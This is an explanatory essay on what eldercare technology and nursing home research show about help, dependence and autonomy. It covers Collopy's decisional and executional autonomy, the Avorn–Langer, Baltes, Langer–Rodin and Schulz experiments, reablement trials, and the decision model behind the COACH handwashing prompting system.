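# What eldercare technology shows about AI assistants, dependence and autonomy

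## What dependence, skill loss and autonomy mean in the care of older people

Eldercare technology is the equipment and software that older people and their carers use to manage loneliness, the risk of accidents at home, and failing strength, balance or memory. Prompting systems monitor a task such as hand-washing and give a cue when the person gets stuck. Walking aids and rehabilitation robots support or guide movement. Reminder apps and satellite navigation take over part of remembering and finding the way, a practice psychologists call cognitive offloading. Companion robots give comfort or company through touch, movement or speech. Telecare links alarms and sensors in the home to a carer or a monitoring centre, and some families add location trackers and cameras. Newer products mix these functions. Langmann (2025), in *Ethics at the Intersection of Intelligent Assistive Technology, Ageing,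 and the Home*, groups smart canes, fall detectors, wheelchairs with sensors and voice assistants such as Alexa in one class.

Researchers have tried such devices on older people for decades, and the results bear on a question people now ask about AI assistants. When does help keep a person capable and in charge, and when does it wear down their skills, their choices or their accurate understanding of what is helping them? An AI assistant here means software that answers, advises, reminds, keeps company or acts for a user, with or without a robot body. The question is hard to answer in old age because many users are losing abilities anyway, so a device that speeds up the loss can seem to be helping with a decline that would have happened without it.

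### Daily activities and two kinds of autonomy

Nurses and doctors usually describe an older person's independence in terms of activities of daily living, which are basic self-care tasks such as washing, dressing, eating and moving about. Sidney Katz and his team at the Benjamin Rose Hospital in Cleveland proposed the idea in the 1950s. In 1969 Lawton and Brody added the "instrumental" activities a person needs to live alone, such as shopping and handling money. The Barthel index, a common scale from 1965, covers ten items of self-care and mobility and gives a total score from 0 to 100. The rater gives fewer points when the person needs more time or physical help.

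A score like this is a fair guide to how much help somebody needs, but it doesn't show whether that person gets up, washes and eats when and how they want. Health workers use the word "autonomy" both for managing without help and for making one's own decisions. In the interviews behind *Older adult health and primary care*, a nurse described autonomy as shopping, paying the bills and showering without depending on anyone, while a geriatrician held that a physically dependent patient is still fully able to make decisions.

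The gerontologist Bart Collopy had already separated these meanings in *Autonomy in Long Term Care* (1988), which examines six such polarities through case studies of the conflicts they cause. Decisional autonomy is making one's own choices, whoever carries them out, while executional autonomy is carrying them out oneself. A woman whose hands are too stiff for buttons and zips may have a nurse dress her every morning in clothes she has picked herself. On a scale of daily activities she counts as dependent in dressing, yet she has full decisional autonomy over what she wears. If the nurse, short of time, begins to pick the clothes as well, the woman loses that autonomy but her score stays the same.

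Older people in care want to do things for themselves and to have a say in decisions, including what they wear and when they go to bed. More than half of the 41 studies in the review *Wishes and Needs of Nursing Home Residents* found this.

For *How older adults with physical impairments maintain their autonomy in nursing homes* (Van Loon, Janssen and colleagues, 2023), a researcher shadowed 17 residents of two Dutch care units for about three hours each, through morning care, meals and activities. One woman could no longer express herself in words but still made choices and acted on them herself. She wheeled herself to her mirror, put on jewellery and lipstick with one hand, and chose among her three perfumes. Another resident left even the decisions about her clothes to her daughter, whom she trusted and who came every day and knew her taste. A third could decide and say what she wanted,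 but the nurse disregarded her decision. She said that she felt unwell and did not want a shower. The nurse answered that it was Friday, shower day, and kept putting on the woman's slippers while she kicked them away.

Staff also guessed what residents wanted. A volunteer wheeled one resident to the bingo table because she had always liked bingo, and a therapist then moved her to another table because she liked quizzes. She enjoyed the quiz, but neither of them had asked her. The observations covered seventeen people in two units, too few to show how common any of this is. They do show that people can keep their decisional autonomy while receiving a great deal of physical help, and that this depends on whether the helper responds to what the person wants.

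In *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*, Jiaxin An (2025) draws on feminist philosophy for the view that a person exercises autonomy by handing tasks to those who can carry out the person's decisions. The daughter with the blouses fits that description, but the nurse with the slippers does not. Autonomy also includes the freedom to decline or withdraw, according to *Key professional stakeholders roles in promoting older people's autonomy in residential care*. An cites research in which many older adults preferred software assistants that wait for a request. Some liked proactive assistants, which start interactions themselves, for example with a reminder to exercise, but insisted on being able to turn that feature off.

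People around an older person easily confuse the two kinds of autonomy, usually by underestimating the person's ability to decide. Maitland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, quotes Collopy's warning that carers may take "physical frailty as cognitive frailty" and then override choices the person is well able to make. Maitland's example of a better outcome is Mrs. Moran, an 88-year-old widow with heart failure who lives up a flight of stairs. Her children feared the stairs, and one son offered to buy her a flat across the street in a building with a lift. She refused. In the end she went home, agreed to wear an alarm button, and promised not to go downstairs unless one of her children was there. She still chose where to live, though she gave up going downstairs alone. If she uses the stairs less, she may also lose the strength to climb them and become more dependent.

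### When dependence compensates and when it causes the loss

Dependence means needing a person or device in order to do something, and it is not harmful in itself. A man with paralysed legs depends on his wheelchair because he cannot get around without it. Another man can still walk, slowly and with effort, when he is given the same kind of wheelchair. He gets around faster but walks less, loses muscle, and after some months cannot walk at all. Someone who met both men at that point would see the same dependence, but the chair compensated the first man for an ability he had already lost, while it helped to cause the second man's loss. Only the second man's dependence is harmful in the sense that matters here, because the help itself reduced what he could otherwise have done.

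Help can weaken an older person's abilities through disuse. Other people may also reward an older person for accepting help and ignore what the person does alone, a pattern psychologists call learned dependency. But help can also preserve abilities. A walking frame that gives a frightened person the confidence to go out every day may help keep their legs strong.

Langmann reviewed 23 publications on the ethics of assistive technology for older people at home, 20 of which discuss autonomy, and found that over-reliance on devices was a central concern. Only five of the publications were empirical studies, so the review gives little evidence of how often over-reliance occurs. Langmann also found the opposing view that self-determination can coexist with dependence on outside support.

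Taking the device away and seeing how the person copes is a bad test on its own. The man with paralysed legs, for example, would fail it completely. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out that people do worse when any useful tool is taken away, and that this by itself is no evidence that the tool damaged them.

### The immediate gain and the lasting effect

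A better test needs two measurements. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, distinguished effects *with* a technology, which appear while a person works with it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain when the person works without it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this distinction to tests of how well people use AI. It calls for observing people both with and without the AI and keeping the two results separate.

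For a device in eldercare, the two quantities are these:

*Immediate gain* = performance with the device − unaided performance before

*Lasting effect* = change in users' unaided performance − change in the comparison group's unaided performance

Unaided performance is how well a person does the task without the device or helper. The comparison group is similar people who did not get the device. Suppose two groups of people with early dementia try to make a cup of tea, which takes ten steps. The numbers in this example are invented.

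| Average steps completed, out of 10 | Device users | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, at the start | 6 | 6 |
| With the device, at the start | 9 | (no device) |
| Unaided, one year later | 4 | 5 |

The immediate gain is three steps, from 6 to 9. The users' unaided performance fell by two steps, from 6 to 4, while the comparison group's fell by one, from 6 to 5, so the lasting effect is a loss of one step.

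Users went from nine steps with the device to four without it a year later. Three of the five lost steps are due to the missing help, and one is due to a decline that the comparison group also had. The device may have caused the loss of the remaining step. Someone who saw only the users' two results might blame the device for all five.

The result of this sum depends heavily on the comparison group. If that group had also fallen to four, the lasting effect would be zero, and the device would have compensated without harm. If it had fallen to three, the lasting effect would be +1, and the device would have protected a skill. The users' own figures are the same in all three versions. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues therefore argue that a simple before-and-after comparison is generally not enough, because the people without the device are changing too.

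The lasting effect of a device, whether or not it uses AI, may differ from one ability to another, so a person can keep a skill and still lose confidence or judgement. The effect may also grow or fade with time, so a test the day after the device is removed can give a different result from a test two months later. For designers, comparing a version that does every step with one that waits before helping may be more useful than comparing people with and without the device.

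A device may still be worth having if its lasting effect is negative. If the users in the example still complete nine steps with it after a year, they are four steps ahead of the comparison group for as long as it works. Some people would gladly accept that trade-off, but they can only do so if somebody has measured the lasting effect and told them about it.

### How to read the trials

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to the device or to a comparison group, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. This is the most reliable way to get the comparison needed to measure the lasting effect. Many trials still don't measure that effect, because the researchers test people only while the device is in use.

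A robot in the shared lounge of a nursing home reaches everybody who sits there, so it is awkward to give it to only some residents. In such cases researchers use a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole homes or wards. This makes the findings less precise, because residents of one home share staff, meals and routines. Their results tend to be similar, so each extra resident adds less information. With 20 residents in each home and a modest correlation of 0.05 between their results, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so 200 residents provide about as much information as 103 people whose results are independent.

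Small engineering projects often use a single-subject reversal design. Researchers observe one person without the device, then with it, then without it again, and often with it once more. If performance rises and falls with the device, the device is the likely cause. This design gives good evidence of an immediate gain even with only a handful of participants. It gives much weaker evidence of lasting effects, because someone who does worse in the second phase without the device may have lost skill by using it or may just be further into the disease.

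Four other terms come up in the results:

- An *effect size*, in its most common form, is the difference between two groups divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. Three points on a scale with a spread of ten is an effect size of 0.3. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but a reader still has to ask what three points mean at breakfast.
- A *hazard ratio* compares how quickly an event, such as a fall or a move to a nursing home, happens in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference. At 0.8, people in the device group who have not yet had the event face a rate 20 per cent lower at any given time.
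- A *quality-adjusted life year* combines length and quality of life. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year at a quality of 0.6 counts as 0.6. Health economists use the unit to compare what different treatments cost for the benefit they bring. A difference of 0.01 is worth less than four days of full health.
- A *proxy rating* comes from a relative or carer who answers on behalf of the older person. The word proxy also covers those who consent or decide for somebody else.

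Proxy ratings deserve some suspicion because the proxy usually knows whether the person has the device and often benefits from it too. Langmann's review found that family carers seem to expect and perceive benefits such as emotional relief more strongly than the older people the technology is meant for. In advanced dementia, though, there may be no other way to get an answer. Direct observation is slower but avoids part of the problem. Because the researcher had watched what residents did, van Loon and colleagues could include two who were unable to answer interview questions.

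### Four questions for each device

A device's lasting effect is the difference between what people can do unaided after living with it and what similar people who never had it can do. If a study did not measure this difference, good results while people are using the device cannot establish it.

An older person's autonomy depends partly on who chose the device and whether the person can refuse it, change it or switch it off. Langmann found repeated reports of relatives pressing older people to accept technology, often to relieve their own worry. The older person may give in and become passive, which the family may mistake for acceptance. Control can also shift later, when the person's memory fails and someone else has to decide on the settings.

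One question is whether the person correctly understands what is helping them. If they mistake a robot for a living animal or a chatbot for a human friend, critics can object that they are being deceived, even if the company does them good. The question also applies to practical facts, such as who receives the pictures from a camera.

An older person may lose a device they depend on because its battery fails, the company closes, or a trial ends and the researchers collect their equipment. The loss can cause practical problems, and may also cause grief if the device was company. Someone needs to anticipate this, but the dependence can be hard to notice while the device works. If a man completes nine of ten steps in a task with his device, his visiting daughter has no reason to suspect that he can manage only four without it.

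## Nursing home experiments in which human help reduced ability

Psychologists tested how help affects nursing home residents well before the residents had robots or talking assistants. The helper in their experiments was a nurse, a researcher or a visiting student, so faulty technology can't explain the harm that some of the experiments found. Most of this work appeared between 1976 and 1994, and parts of it are weaker than their fame suggests.

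### Help with a jigsaw puzzle

The physician Jerry Avorn and the psychologist Ellen Langer published the most direct test, *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients*, in 1982. They randomly divided 72 residents with a mean age of 78 into three groups. Everyone first worked on a simple jigsaw puzzle alone. Over the next four sessions, a researcher helped one group with the puzzle and gave another group only spoken encouragement. The third group had no sessions. Then everyone worked on a puzzle alone again.

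In that last test, the helped residents did worse than those the researchers had left alone. They also rated the puzzle as harder and tended to be less confident, though the evidence for lower confidence was weaker. Residents who had received only encouragement did better than those who had received help.

The helped residents had spent four sessions with the puzzle and the untouched group had spent none, so lack of practice can't explain this result. Something about being helped must have outweighed the benefit of practice. The women who watched someone else fit their pieces may have concluded that they weren't capable and tried less hard, which would fit their higher ratings of the difficulty. They may also have learned to wait for the helper, who was absent on the day of the test. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and the two would call for different remedies.

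The design measures the lasting effect of help, which few later studies of eldercare devices do. But doing jigsaw puzzles is not a skill people need to live independently, and with about 24 people in each group, a few participants having a bad day could shift the averages. The test also came soon after the sessions, so the loss might have disappeared within weeks.

The toy task could overstate or understate how much help erodes self-care. Someone who has dressed herself for seventy years may not lose the habit after four mornings of help, but nursing home staff may dress her every morning for years. It would be unethical for researchers to help a capable person dress until she could no longer do it herself, so the evidence on self-care has to come from observing what staff already do.

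### What staff respond to during morning care

Margret Baltes, a psychologist who studied dependence in old age for much of her career, had observers sit in on ordinary care and record each act by a resident or staff member in order. They coded a resident's act as independent if she did a piece of self-care herself, and as dependent if she asked for help or let someone else do it. They coded a staff member's act by whether it supported dependence or independence. If a resident began to wash her face and the nurse took the cloth and finished the job, the observers would record an independent act followed by support for dependence.

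The order matters because staff who help everybody all the time will often happen to help just after a request. The analysis therefore asks whether a response is more common after a given act than it is in general:

*Contingency* = how often the response follows the act − how often the response occurs overall

Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 per cent of all staff acts support dependence, but 80 per cent of those that follow a resident's dependent act do so. The difference of 30 percentage points suggests that acting dependently gets residents more help. A difference of zero would mean that staff are equally likely to support dependence whatever the resident does.

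Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980), in *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, applied this method to 36 residents and 17 staff members over 23 days, recording 563 acts by residents and 865 by staff. Residents most often acted independently, while staff most often supported dependence. After a resident did something for herself, staff supported dependence more often than independence. Barton and colleagues concluded that staff were directly sustaining dependent behaviour, while something else, perhaps the residents' own satisfaction, sustained independent behaviour.

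Baltes and her team replicated the study in *On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, observing 40 residents for 14 days on each of three occasions, three months apart. Staff again reliably responded to dependent self-care with support. They ignored independent self-care, giving it no consistent response, whereas staff in the earlier study had tended to override it. Under this pattern of rewards, which underlies learned dependency, a resident who wanted company in the morning could count on it if she needed help with her stockings, but not if she put them on herself.

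In the replication, the pattern was similar for residents in better and worse health, and for newcomers and long-term residents. This weakens the explanation that staff were simply helping the people who needed help. But the residents' behaviour also stayed very stable across the three occasions, so Baltes's team observed a pattern that could keep dependence in place, not people becoming more dependent. *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, a 2026 paper on the sociology of ageing, goes further and says that staff may create needs in residents who did not have them, which observation alone can't establish.

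Baltes then investigated whether this pattern occurred only in nursing homes. She and Hans-Werner Wahl observed older people living in the community and found that the people around them also responded to dependent acts with support (*The Dependency-Support Script in Institutions: Generalization to Community Settings*, 1992). A husband may do up his wife's buttons as soon as she fumbles, even though he has no shift to finish and no other residents waiting. Hurry and institutional routine therefore don't fully explain the pattern. Some of it probably comes from kindness and the belief that old people need help.

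A trial of staff training gave better evidence that the staff's behaviour was a cause. In *Maintenance and Rehabilitation of Independence in Old Age* (1994), Baltes, Eva-Maria Neumann and Susan Zank taught nursing staff to notice and support what residents did for themselves, and compared them with untrained staff. The trained staff gave more support for independence, and their residents began to do more of their own care. Those residents must have kept some of the ability all along but lost the occasion or a reason to use it. This kind of dependence is easier to reverse than wasted muscle, although years of not dressing oneself could lead to muscle wasting too.

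Nursing home staff still take over residents' tasks. In *The Support of Autonomy for Nursing Home Residents with Dementia*, Hoek, Verbeek and colleagues (2019) made 1,815 structured observations of morning care with 55 residents on eight Dutch wards. Individual staff members took over whether or not the resident could make the choice involved, and staff controlled the choice in almost every category observed, from getting up to breakfast. Hoek and colleagues studied decisions rather than rewards, so they did not replicate Baltes, but their results suggest that residents lose control over decisions in the same half-hour in which they lose practice at washing and dressing.

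Training now tends to teach staff specific techniques rather than just urge them to encourage people. *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence*, a 2025 experiment in dementia care, taught staff to break a task into steps and to use least-to-most prompting. The carer starts with the smallest cue that might work, such as a word or a gesture, and gives more help only if the person remains stuck. The paper recommends supervision and positive feedback after the course. It warns that workload may prevent staff from using the method, since waiting for someone to dress herself takes longer than dressing her. It also calls for research into what people with dementia think of being prompted this way.

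### Choice, a plant and a corrected statistic

Six years before the puzzle study, Langer ran the reverse experiment with the psychologist Judith Rodin. They suspected that many residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing left to decide, and that this was partly reversible. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), one group of residents heard a talk about their responsibility for themselves, got some real choices, and each had a plant to look after. The comparison group heard that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff watered their plants.

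The nursing home was in Hamden, Connecticut. According to *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* in the World Database of Happiness, an archive of research findings, the home's administrator gave the talk about personal responsibility on the fourth floor and the talk about staff responsibility on the second. Three weeks later, average happiness had risen from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fallen from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. Langer and Rodin also reported significant gains in alertness and active participation.

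The follow-up 18 months later made the study famous. Nurses still rated the responsibility group more favourably than the comparison group. Seven of the 47 people in the responsibility group (15 per cent) had died, against 13 of the 44 in the comparison group (30 per cent). Rodin and Langer first reported a *z* of 3.14 for this difference. The *z* value measures how far a result is from what one would expect if the treatment did nothing. A *z* of 3.14 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.002, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about two of every thousand such studies.

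That figure was wrong. A year later Rodin and Langer published an erratum, which Hall quotes in *Hotels and houseplants*. They lowered *z* to 1.73, called the outcome "only marginally significant" and asked for a more cautious reading of the deaths. The corrected *p*-value is about 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. In an email exchange with the psychologist McKelvie (2014), his colleague Christopher Green ran a more common test on the same deaths and got a chi-square of 2.84, below the 3.84 required for significance.

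Hall's conclusion that there was no true effect on mortality is also too strong. The raw counts give a difference of 15 percentage points in favour of the responsibility group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from 2 points in favour of the comparison group to 32 points in favour of the responsibility group. With only 91 people, the study could not distinguish a large benefit from none. The correction has had little influence. The trade magazine McKnight's reported a count by the psychologist James Coyne, one of Langer's harshest critics, who found 848 citations of the plant study and six of the erratum.

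McKelvie replied to the critics that deaths were only a small part of the results, and that the people who rated the residents did not know which group each belonged to. That is a fair defence of the other measures against biased scoring, but it doesn't rule out existing differences between the floors. Langer and Rodin chose at random which floor got which talk, so there was in effect only one random assignment. If the fourth floor had a kinder night nurse or, as Hall suggests, fitter residents who could manage the stairs, the difference would look like an effect of the plants and the talk. The usual correction for residents who share a home can't fix this, because one floor per treatment gives no way to estimate how much floors differ anyway. The treatment also combined the talk, the choices and the small daily exercise of tending a plant, and any one of these might have produced the whole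 effect.

There have been a few small replications. Around 1980 George Banziger and Sharon Roush repeated the experiment in Ohio with bird feeders in place of plants, and added a group that heard no talk at all. *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)* in the World Database of Happiness gives the average happiness scores of the 40 residents two weeks before and three weeks after:

| Group | Residents' own ratings | Staff ratings |
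|---|---|---|
| Responsibility talk and a bird feeder | 4.07 → 5.42 | 5.86 → 7.43 |
| Talk about dependence on staff | 3.61 → 3.69 | 4.92 → 5.84 |
| No talk | 3.83 → 3.67 | 4.50 → 6.25 |

Only the residents with bird feeders reported becoming happier. The staff, however, saw slightly more improvement in the residents who had received nothing. The staff's scores for the bird-feeder group did improve significantly, so anyone who looked only at those scores would have seen a benefit that the untreated group shared. The residents' own ratings are better evidence, though residents who have just heard a rousing talk from the head of their home may feel some pressure to say they are well.

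In *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, 14 residents heard a message about personal control and got real opportunities to exercise it, while 14 others heard a message about the home's commitment to caring for them. The first group reported higher competence and self-esteem. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences*, a larger review, similarly links feelings of autonomy to better physical and psychological well-being, and feelings of being controlled to worse. Well-being may also increase autonomy, since staff can more easily leave choices to a resident who is well. The review also found that residents could rely on staff and still feel autonomous, depending on how the nurses behaved.

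These studies support the claim that residents feel better, at least for some weeks, when they have decisions to make and something to look after. None of them measured whether choosing a film or watering a plant kept residents able to wash or walk.

### When the student visits stopped

In *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged* (1976), Richard Schulz tested a different way of giving residents control. He arranged for university students to visit residents of a retirement home, whom he divided into four groups of about ten. Residents in the first group decided how often the student came and for how long. Those in the second had no say but knew in advance when the visit would be. The third group received visits without warning, and the fourth received none.

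Residents who controlled the visits did better on measures of health and mood than those who had random visits or none. But residents who only knew when to expect their visitor did about as well, so Schulz could not attribute the benefit to control itself. Knowing when a visitor is coming gives a person something to look forward to, which may help as much as being able to change the time.

After the study ended and the students stopped visiting, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa consulted the residents' records and carers at 24, 30 and 42 months. *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions: Findings and Ethical Issues* (1978) reports that the benefits had disappeared. The residents who had gained most, those who could control or predict the visits, had declined steeply after the visits stopped, while those who had received random visits or none stayed fairly stable. The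 groups were so small that two or three serious illnesses could account for much of the decline. Still, only the two groups that had benefited declined steeply, as one would expect if losing the visits caused the harm.

This seems to contradict the plant study, where nurses still saw benefits after 18 months. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that the results differed because residents could attribute their improvement to different causes. The talk in Connecticut told residents that they were responsible for their own lives, and nobody came back to withdraw the message or collect the plants. A resident in Schulz's study could attribute her better weeks to a particular student and a schedule, both of which the researchers provided. The explanation is plausible, but Schulz and Hanusa proposed it after seeing the results, and the two studies differed in many other ways.

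Schulz and Hanusa also raised an ethical issue. Researchers often assume a pleasant intervention is harmless, so they may think little about how it ends. If people can end up worse off than if nobody had visited them, the ending is part of the treatment, and participants should know about it before they agree to take part. Someone should also plan what will replace the visits. Companies that place talking companion robots with lonely people have the same obligation.

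Losing a skill and losing a support are different harms. Avorn and Langer's residents did a task less well after receiving help with it. The students who visited Schulz's residents had not taken over any of their tasks, and practice at dressing or walking would not have protected the residents from missing their visitors.

### Reablement: retraining people at home

If unnecessary help reduces ability, a different kind of help should be able to restore some of it. Home care services in several countries now attempt this through reablement, in which staff coach an older person for a limited period to do tasks herself instead of doing them for her. For example, a therapist and a client might agree that the client will shower without help by spring. The care worker then stands by while she practises, and the service provides less help as she manages more.

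The trials have been disappointing so far. *Interprofessional homebased reablement intervention for older adults in Sweden* (Gustafsson, Söderman and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 237 people who had applied for home care to either reablement or ordinary home care. A specially trained team of 21, including nurses, physiotherapists, occupational therapists and a social worker, visited the reablement group for up to three months, sometimes several times a day. Clients worked on goals such as climbing the stairs or taking the bus alone. Both groups improved on almost everything the researchers measured. Three months after the programme, life satisfaction averaged 70.0 out of 100 in the reablement group and 67.5 in the other group. The reablement group used 30.7 hours of home care, compared with 33.5 in the other group. Neither difference was statistically significant.

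People often apply for home care at a low point, such as after a hospital stay, and many recover somewhat whatever care they receive. Without the comparison group, Gustafsson and colleagues' trial would have looked like a success. Ordinary care in that Swedish town also included rehabilitation from the same professions when a client needed it. The trial therefore compared intensive coaching with fairly good care, and it provides little evidence about how coaching compares with doing everything for people.

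In a Dutch trial, Metzelthin, Rooijackers and colleagues (2021) tried to change the habits of existing staff, much as Baltes, Neumann and Zank had done. They assigned five of ten home care teams to a programme called "Stay Active at Home" and followed 313 staff and 264 clients from all ten teams for a year (*Effectiveness Of A Staff Training Program To Stimulate Physical Activity In Homecare*). *Process evaluation of a reablement training program for homecare staff* describes the course, which began with a two-hour meeting, continued with one-hour team meetings over six months, and ended with a refresher at nine months. Staff learned to assess what clients could still do, motivate them, set goals with them and involve their families.

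The clients sat just as much as before, according to the movement sensors they wore, and they did no better in daily functioning or falls. The programme doesn't seem to have changed the staff much. Their confidence that they could encourage clients did not differ significantly between trained and untrained teams, except among those who had followed the programme more closely. If most care workers kept helping as they always had, the trial shows that this course was too weak, but it doesn't show what would happen to clients whose carers did less for them.

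The best recent evidence for people with dementia comes from an Australian trial that Jeon, Simpson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Effectiveness of the Interdisciplinary Home-bAsed Reablement Programme (I-HARP)*. They aimed to recruit 170 pairs, each a person with dementia and a family carer, but the pandemic cut recruitment to 130. Half the pairs received reablement, which included up to six visits from an occupational therapist and four from a nurse, support sessions for the carer, and small home modifications or devices worth up to 1,000 Australian dollars. After the programme, scores for independence in daily activities had fallen in both groups, by 6.2 points out of 100 with reablement and 9.7 without. The adjusted difference was 3.2 points, with a confidence interval from −3.3 to 9.8. Jeon and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a benefit of about six points, and the result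 neither shows nor rules out a benefit of that size.

Among the 66 people with mild dementia, the difference was larger, at 9.0 points after the programme and 12.2 points a year after the start. This is plausible, since people with milder dementia have more ability left to keep. But Jeon and colleagues chose this comparison after the trial, and the scores came from family carers who knew whether they had received the programme. A daughter who has spent months learning to let her father make his own breakfast may well notice more of what he can do. A new trial restricted to people with mild dementia, and scored by someone other than the family carer, would be a better test.

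In *The components and effects of home rehabilitation on activities of daily living*, Högstedt, Grooten and colleagues (2026) pooled trials of home rehabilitation for frail older people. Three of their 27 trials tested reablement, and together these showed no significant effect on physical performance or on the tasks clients had chosen to work on. They rated the certainty of this evidence as low or very low. They left out programmes delivered mainly by home help staff, the form of reablement most relevant to Baltes's findings.

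In trials with 1,048 participants, training that therapists built around everyday activities improved basic self-care by an effect size of 0.29, which is small but fairly well established. It did not improve shopping, cooking and the other activities needed to live alone. The gain came from having people practise washing and dressing with a therapist, and from adapting their homes so that they could. Telling care workers to do less is cheaper, but these trials are not evidence that it would bring the same gain.

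Researchers are now testing reablement in the kind of institution where Baltes made her observations. *Reablement in Residential Aged Care (Re-RAC)*, the protocol for a randomised trial in Sweden, is based on evidence that life in such homes often makes residents passive. An Australian evaluation, *Multidisciplinary Allied Health Reablement Model of Care for Older People*, reports better physical function among participants in residential care and in the community, although results varied so much between people that the gain in mobility is uncertain. Participants and staff in the Australian programme worried about what would happen after it ended, because no support was planned to maintain the gains.

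## COACH, a system that prompts people with dementia only when needed

COACH (Cognitive Orthosis for Assisting aCtivities in the Home) is a computer system that monitors a person with dementia washing their hands and plays a prompt when they seem to be stuck. Someone with moderate dementia may sit at a washbasin with the soap within reach and not know what to do next, and usually a carer tells them. Engineers and occupational therapists in Toronto began building COACH in the early 2000s to do the same job.

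*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial of COACH's third version with six residents of a Toronto nursing home. The designers wanted COACH to give assistance as needed, the least help that lets a person finish the task, and to give less as the person manages more. Some robots that train people to walk follow the same principle. COACH applies it through a calculation that required the designers to put a number on the harm of an unnecessary prompt.

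### From the camera to the prompt

The designers chose handwashing because it is fairly safe but takes planning and initiative, which people with dementia often lack. The task has five essential steps: turn the water on, use the soap, rinse, turn the water off, and dry. The first two can come in either order.

A camera on the ceiling films the basin. Software tracks each hand and the towel as a small cluster of coloured specks that must stay close together, so it can follow a hand that changes shape or disappears under the towel. It then converts the positions into places, such as "at the soap" or "at the taps".

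The camera can't show whether the hands are clean or whether the person knows what she is doing, so COACH estimates both. It assigns probabilities to eight stages of the task, defined by whether the hands are dirty, soapy or clean, whether they are wet or dry, and whether the tap is on or off. It also estimates the person's level of dementia, her awareness, and the kind of prompt she responds to. The software updates its estimates when the hands move somewhere relevant to the task, or when nothing has changed for a long time.

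COACH then uses a policy, a set of rules computed in advance, to choose an action based on the estimate. It can wait, play a light spoken prompt, play a fuller one, add a video of the step, or call the carer. The light prompt for the water includes the person's name, a reminder that she is washing her hands, and the question "Can you turn the water on?" The fuller one includes an instruction to try turning the silver knobs.

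*Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes one session almost second by second. A 92-year-old woman used the soap, turned on the water and began rinsing her hands within 22 seconds, without any prompt. At 40 seconds the water was still running, and COACH played the video prompt to turn it off. She reached for the taps and then stopped with her hands on them. A second prompt at 61 seconds got her moving again, and at 80 seconds she was drying her hands. Her first prompt was already the most detailed one, since COACH's policy doesn't have to start with the lightest cue, as a carer using least-to-most prompting would.

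### The decision model

Hoey and colleagues built the policy with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to plan under uncertainty. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. "Partially observable" means that the system has only indirect evidence of the state. The model has these parts:

- a set of states *s*, here 207,360 combinations of task stage, personal traits and some record-keeping
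- a set of actions *a*, here 25, including waiting and calling the carer
- the probability Pr(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*
- the probability Pr(*o* | *s′*) of an observation *o*, such as "both hands at the taps", in state *s′*
- a reward or cost for each action and its result, with later rewards counting for less.

The estimate, which engineers call the belief, gives each state a probability *b*(*s*). After each action and observation the system updates it:

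*b′*(*s′*) = Pr(*o* | *s′*) × Σₛ Pr(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) / Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*)

The sum predicts where the person is likely to be now. The first factor raises the probability of states that fit the new observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

An invented example with two states, "managing" and "stuck", shows the arithmetic. Suppose the chance that a woman is stuck is 0.2. During each interval of waiting, a person who is managing gets stuck with probability 0.1, and a person who is stuck stays stuck with probability 0.9. The predicted chance that she is stuck after one interval is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. The camera then detects that her hands haven't moved, which happens 60 per cent of the time when people are stuck and 20 per cent of the time when they are managing. This raises the chance to 0.26 × 0.6 / (0.26 × 0.6 + 0.74 × 0.2), or about 0.51. If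 her hands stay still for another interval, repeating both steps raises it to 0.76.

### What an unnecessary prompt costs

Whether to prompt at 0.51 depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose a needless prompt does 2 units of harm, leaving a stuck person without help does 5, and a prompt always works and does no harm when she needs it. If *p* is the chance that she is stuck, the expected harm is 2(1 − *p*) from prompting and 5*p* from waiting. Prompting is better when 5*p* > 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 2/7 (about 0.29).

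A designer who cares more about independence might set the penalty for a needless prompt at 10. The threshold then rises to 10/15, or 2/3.

| Moment | Chance that she is stuck | Needless prompt costs 2 | Needless prompt costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | wait | wait |
| Hands still for one interval | 0.51 | prompt | wait |
| Hands still for two intervals | 0.76 | (already prompted) | prompt |

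Both columns assume the same woman, camera and probabilities. With the higher penalty for prompting, the system waits one more interval, which gives her more time to work it out herself but leaves her without help for longer if she is stuck.

The threshold also depends on how often the person responds to prompts. If she acts on only one prompt in five, and an ignored prompt does no further harm, prompting her when she is stuck saves an average of 1 instead of 5. The threshold is then 2/3 even with the lower penalty. The real policy also accounts for later steps that this example leaves out, so it may wait for the person's next movement to make the situation clearer.

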